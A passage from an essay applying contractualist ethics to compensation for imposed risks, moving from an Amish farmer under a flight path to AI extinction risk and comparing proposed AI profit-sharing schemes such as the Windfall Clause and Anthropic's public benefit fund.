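Planes endanger people on the ground who never agreed to the risk, so air travel would be hard to defend if payment could never help to justify a risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers what we owe such people under *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so we may not kill one person to spare ten million others a slight discomfort,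 because none of the others has a complaint nearly as strong as that person's.

Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling debris during his life. Ten million people are in his position, so we should expect about ten injuries. One day some debris hits Jeb and he loses an arm.

*Ex ante contractualists* judge a principle by each person's prospects beforehand. They permit air travel because Jeb's complaint about a one-in-a-million risk is weaker than a passenger's complaint about never being able to fly. *Ex post contractualists* point out that somebody will almost certainly lose a limb. They give that person's complaint its full weight, even though nobody knows yet who he is. Since that complaint outweighs any passenger's, their view seems to rule out all air travel.

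Compensation changes both results. If $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury, an airline could pay that sum to each person it injures, or pay all ten million people 50 cents now and nothing later. Each scheme is worth 50 cents to Jeb beforehand, so the ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the one that compensates him after the accident. If the flat payment were $1, she would have to prefer it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has just lost his arm that he has already been paid his dollar.

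Ex ante contractualists could reply that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough flat payment would still persuade them to take it instead, and suggests $10,000. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, while compensating ten victims would cost about $5 million, so passengers might have a complaint too. He thinks they could spread the cost so that each pays little. But a few dollars would probably be enough to tempt people of ordinary caution, and the callousness would remain.

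The ex post view gives a better answer about Jeb. It permits air travel as long as victims receive something close to full compensation, because the strongest remaining complaint is then passengers' complaint against a ban. Endörfer adds that nobody may fire a gun at another person's legs just because he is willing to pay for the injury, since people can reject such treatment however much or little it harms them. Those who must fund the compensation can also object if it is ruinously expensive.

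No payment makes up for death. When a practice will foreseeably kill people, Endörfer would generally permit it only if banning it would lead to more deaths. We let ambulances run red lights, although they sometimes kill pedestrians, because they save more people than they kill. AI developers could use this argument if they expected to save more lives than they endangered, but the argument doesn't depend on paying anybody.

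### When everyone dies together

Endörfer writes about routine risks like air travel and sets one-off gambles aside. His test for foreseeable harm shows why the difference matters. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it or, in other words, if it is nearly certain that at least one of them will.

These two descriptions give different results for an AI catastrophe. If eight billion people each have a 5% chance of dying, each person's risk is far greater than one in eight billion, and the expected number of deaths is 400 million. But since everyone would die together, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. On his second description, the deaths aren't foreseeable, and even an ex post contractualist may discount them.

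It would be strange to treat a 5% risk of death more leniently because everyone would live or die together. If the risks were independent, about 400 million people would almost certainly die, and the ex post contractualist would object on behalf of each of them. Linking everyone's fate makes no one safer, and it adds the danger that humanity will end. A contractualist who wants to avoid this leniency has to count each person's risk even when the catastrophe will probably not happen.

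The ex ante view does this, but it may support the developers' case. In the earlier example of an AI programme with a 5% chance of killing everyone, the grandson's chance of dying within ten years rises by about four percentage points, and his grandmother's falls by sixteen. If only the size of the change matters, she has a stronger complaint against a ban than he has against the programme. He could answer that he has many more years to lose.

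He can also object to a programme that gives him nothing. On both versions of contractualism, people can generally reject an uncompensated risk if the others could compensate them at little cost. A developer may therefore have a duty to pay people even when the payment doesn't permit him to endanger them.

### Fear and insurance

Nozick gives further reasons why a promise to pay isn't enough, one of which is fear. The man warned about his arm spent the month afraid, though he probably wouldn't have worried about his car. A rule that allowed assaults with compensation would frighten everybody, including people who were never attacked and so would receive nothing.

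An attacker could offer to pay for all this fear too, but hardly anyone could afford it. (Nozick wonders in a footnote whether he might hand out tranquillisers instead.)

With AI, death is a bigger problem than fear. Nozick observes that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule allowing it on condition of full compensation amounts to a ban. He suggests a partial solution. Suppose a man faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and his estate will receive $10 million if he dies. He can't use that money once he is dead, but while he is alive he can sell the right to it to a company, perhaps for a little under $10,000. He is then paid something for the risk while he can still spend it.

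This depends on the company outliving him. No company would buy the right to a payment that falls due only if everyone is dead, and no insurer could sell a policy against extinction. Compensation for a risk of extinction can be paid afterwards only if the extinction does not happen, in which case the people receiving it do not need it.

Nozick also asks whether people may put others at risk if they couldn't pay for the damage. Banning a risky activity can cause hardship for the people who are stopped from doing it. Someone with epilepsy who is banned from driving has to pay for taxis, and Nozick thinks the people protected by the ban may owe that person compensation. But he thinks the residents near a factory owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using a dangerous process. AI developers look more like the factory owner, although a ban on their work might also deprive the public of new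 medicines.

### Half a million dollars each

Jeb's insurance pays only the people who are hurt, whereas people receive a share of the profits from AI only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. That share has to be larger to make up for the cases in which they get nothing.

If people value their lives at *V* and the chance of catastrophe is *r*, they lose *rV* on average. A payment of *x* that arrives only if they survive is worth (1 − *r*)*x* beforehand, so *x* must be at least *rV*/(1 − *r*) to offset that loss. At $10 million a life, a 5% risk requires a payment of about $526,000 per person.

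| Risk of killing everyone | Payment to each survivor | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $101,000 | $808 trillion |
| 5% | $526,000 | $4.2 quadrillion |
| 20% | $2.5 million | $20 quadrillion |

The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so $4.2 quadrillion is between 35 and 40 years of its output. Poor people would accept less than $10 million, but even at a tenth of that value, the bill for a 5% risk would be about four years of output.

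These sums are probably too low, because they treat a large risk as many small ones added together. Regulators base their $10 million figure on people's choices about tiny risks, such as taking $1,000 extra for a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of death. The same people wouldn't necessarily accept certain death for $10 million. Each extra dollar matters less to them as they get more money, so they would want a larger payment for each equal increase in risk.

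For example, suppose a woman has $1 million to spend over the rest of her life, and each doubling of that sum adds the same amount to her satisfaction. Set the value of her life with her present wealth at 10 and the value of death at 0. Measuring *x* in millions of dollars, the payment that leaves her level satisfies

(1 − *r*)[10 + ln(1 + *x*)] = 10.

For very small risks, this gives the usual $10 million per expected death. She would want about $693,000 instead of $526,000 for a 5% risk, $11.2 million instead of $2.5 million for a 20% risk, and about $22 billion for a 50% risk. Other assumptions would give other figures, and some people wouldn't take a 50% risk for any amount.

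It is also unclear who could pay. Almost everyone on Earth is supposed to receive this money, so most of it can't come from existing wealth without taking it from the people who receive it. It would have to come from new wealth that AI creates. Developers could instead offer longer and healthier lives through new medicine, which might be worth far more than $526,000 to the grandmother. Anyone the medicine never reaches would still need the money.

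### A promise to share the windfall

None of the actual proposals comes close to these sums, and most have a different purpose. In an early one, *The Windfall Clause*, Oxford researchers O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. One reason they gave was that "humanity at large will have borne the risk" of the innovations. They were also worried about unemployment, inequality and political instability.

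Under O'Keefe and colleagues' preliminary formula, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. They give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or almost 10% of its profits.

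Shared among eight billion people, that comes to $61 each. Even if the company paid this every year, it would take more than 8,000 years to reach $526,000 per person, ignoring inflation.

The promise would cost little to make. If a company had a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the expected cost would have a present value of about $650 million, not vastly more than the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They accept that taxing the profits might be better. But a tax requires a political majority, while a promise requires persuading only the companies, and a voluntary fund could more easily pay people in other countries. Because only the companies would have to agree, the public would have no vote on the promise, which makes it a poor substitute for consent.

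### Five per cent

The proposals of 2026 have been mostly American. In April, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that the government would manage and AI companies would partly finance. According to Fortune (2026), the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan a starting point rather than a prescription. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper focuses mostly on the United States, although OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

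By June, President Trump was planning talks with AI companies about giving Americans a stake in them, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted that stake to be 50%. No legal mechanism existed for either idea, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported discussions about giving the government 5% of OpenAI and the conflict this might create for regulators. The conflict is that a government with a stake in a company would earn less if it made the company slow down.

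In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5% of six large AI companies at about $800 billion, which they argue is far too little even for America's needs. That sum is about $2,400 per American, or $100 per person worldwide. Half of these companies would be worth $8 trillion, or $1,000 per person worldwide, which is roughly the right compensation for a 0.01% risk.

Anthropic announced a fund of its own in October. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if its stockholders approve, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations". The announcement gives the example of helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, not people whose lives it endangers. At a valuation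 of $1 trillion, 5% would be worth about $6 for each person in the world. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that, together with earlier pledges, about 20% of the shares would serve public purposes.

Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He then promised one share in his company SpaceX to "every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At $146 a share, one share for each of 73 million children would be worth about $10.7 billion.

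| Scheme | Who gets the money | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Not settled, possibly people anywhere | After profits pass 0.1% of world output | Companies choose whether to sign |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | American citizens | As the investments pay returns | The US government |
| 5% government stake | The US government, for Americans | Not settled | The companies and the government |
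| Anthropic's fund | Charities or chosen groups | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Musk's pledge | Children in the United States | 2027 | Musk |

Several of these may never happen. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump's latest comment about taking the stakes was "I might". Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that, as of October, Anthropic had not disclosed detailed rules for who would control its fund or qualify for money.

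People could presumably turn down the money under any of these schemes, but they would still face the risk. Americans could at least vote on the schemes that involve their government. A farmer in Kenya couldn't, and only the Windfall Clause and perhaps Anthropic's fund could pay her anything.

### Whether a small share changes the verdict

Paying the exposed a small share might seem to turn a plain harm into mutually beneficial exploitation. The hiker who bought water gained from an unfair deal. The farmer would also gain if a developer sent her $100, although she never agreed to anything.

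But $100 doesn't make her better off if it would cost $526,000 to compensate her for the risk. She is still worse off ex ante, though by slightly less than she would be without the payment. The payment would also make little difference to people who also get the new medicine. In the earlier example, people gained if their chance of dying without the programme was above about 9.5%. If a life is valued at $10 million, an extra $100 would lower that threshold by only about 0.002 percentage points.

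The share looks much better when judged ex post, by how things turned out. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the farmer is alive and has an extra $100, so the developer can truthfully say that she ended up better off. He could say the same if he had paid her a dollar. Because nobody would survive the catastrophe to judge the payment, anyone who applied an ex post test would find that the payment had left people better off. That is a good reason not to rely on the test here.

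Paying the farmer also doesn't by itself turn harm into exploitation, because exploitation requires the developer to gain something from her, and the payment costs him money. If he was already profiting by leaving her with a risk he should have removed, as the tannery profits from its neighbour, he was exploiting her before he paid.

It could do so if it bought him something. A recent poll reported by The National found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast. Suppose a company won such people over with a small dividend, which worked best on those who badly needed the money. It would then be getting their acquiescence cheaply because they were poor, which is much closer to the hiker's case. Hayenhjelm has a similar worry about judging compensation by whether it leaves the victim no worse off. By that standard, one could do almost anything to people who are poor enough,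 provided someone paid for their food and shelter.

A much larger share could leave the farmer better off even ex ante. The developer might still be exploiting her if he kept too much of the surplus, and he would still have decided for her, as the firm did for Ruth. More money could make the division fair, but to stop deciding for her he would have to give her some control. Shares sometimes bring control, but the American government got no board seat when it bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, according to CoinGape. Even if the public received a 5% stake with full voting rights, the other shareholders could outvote it on whether to release the next model.
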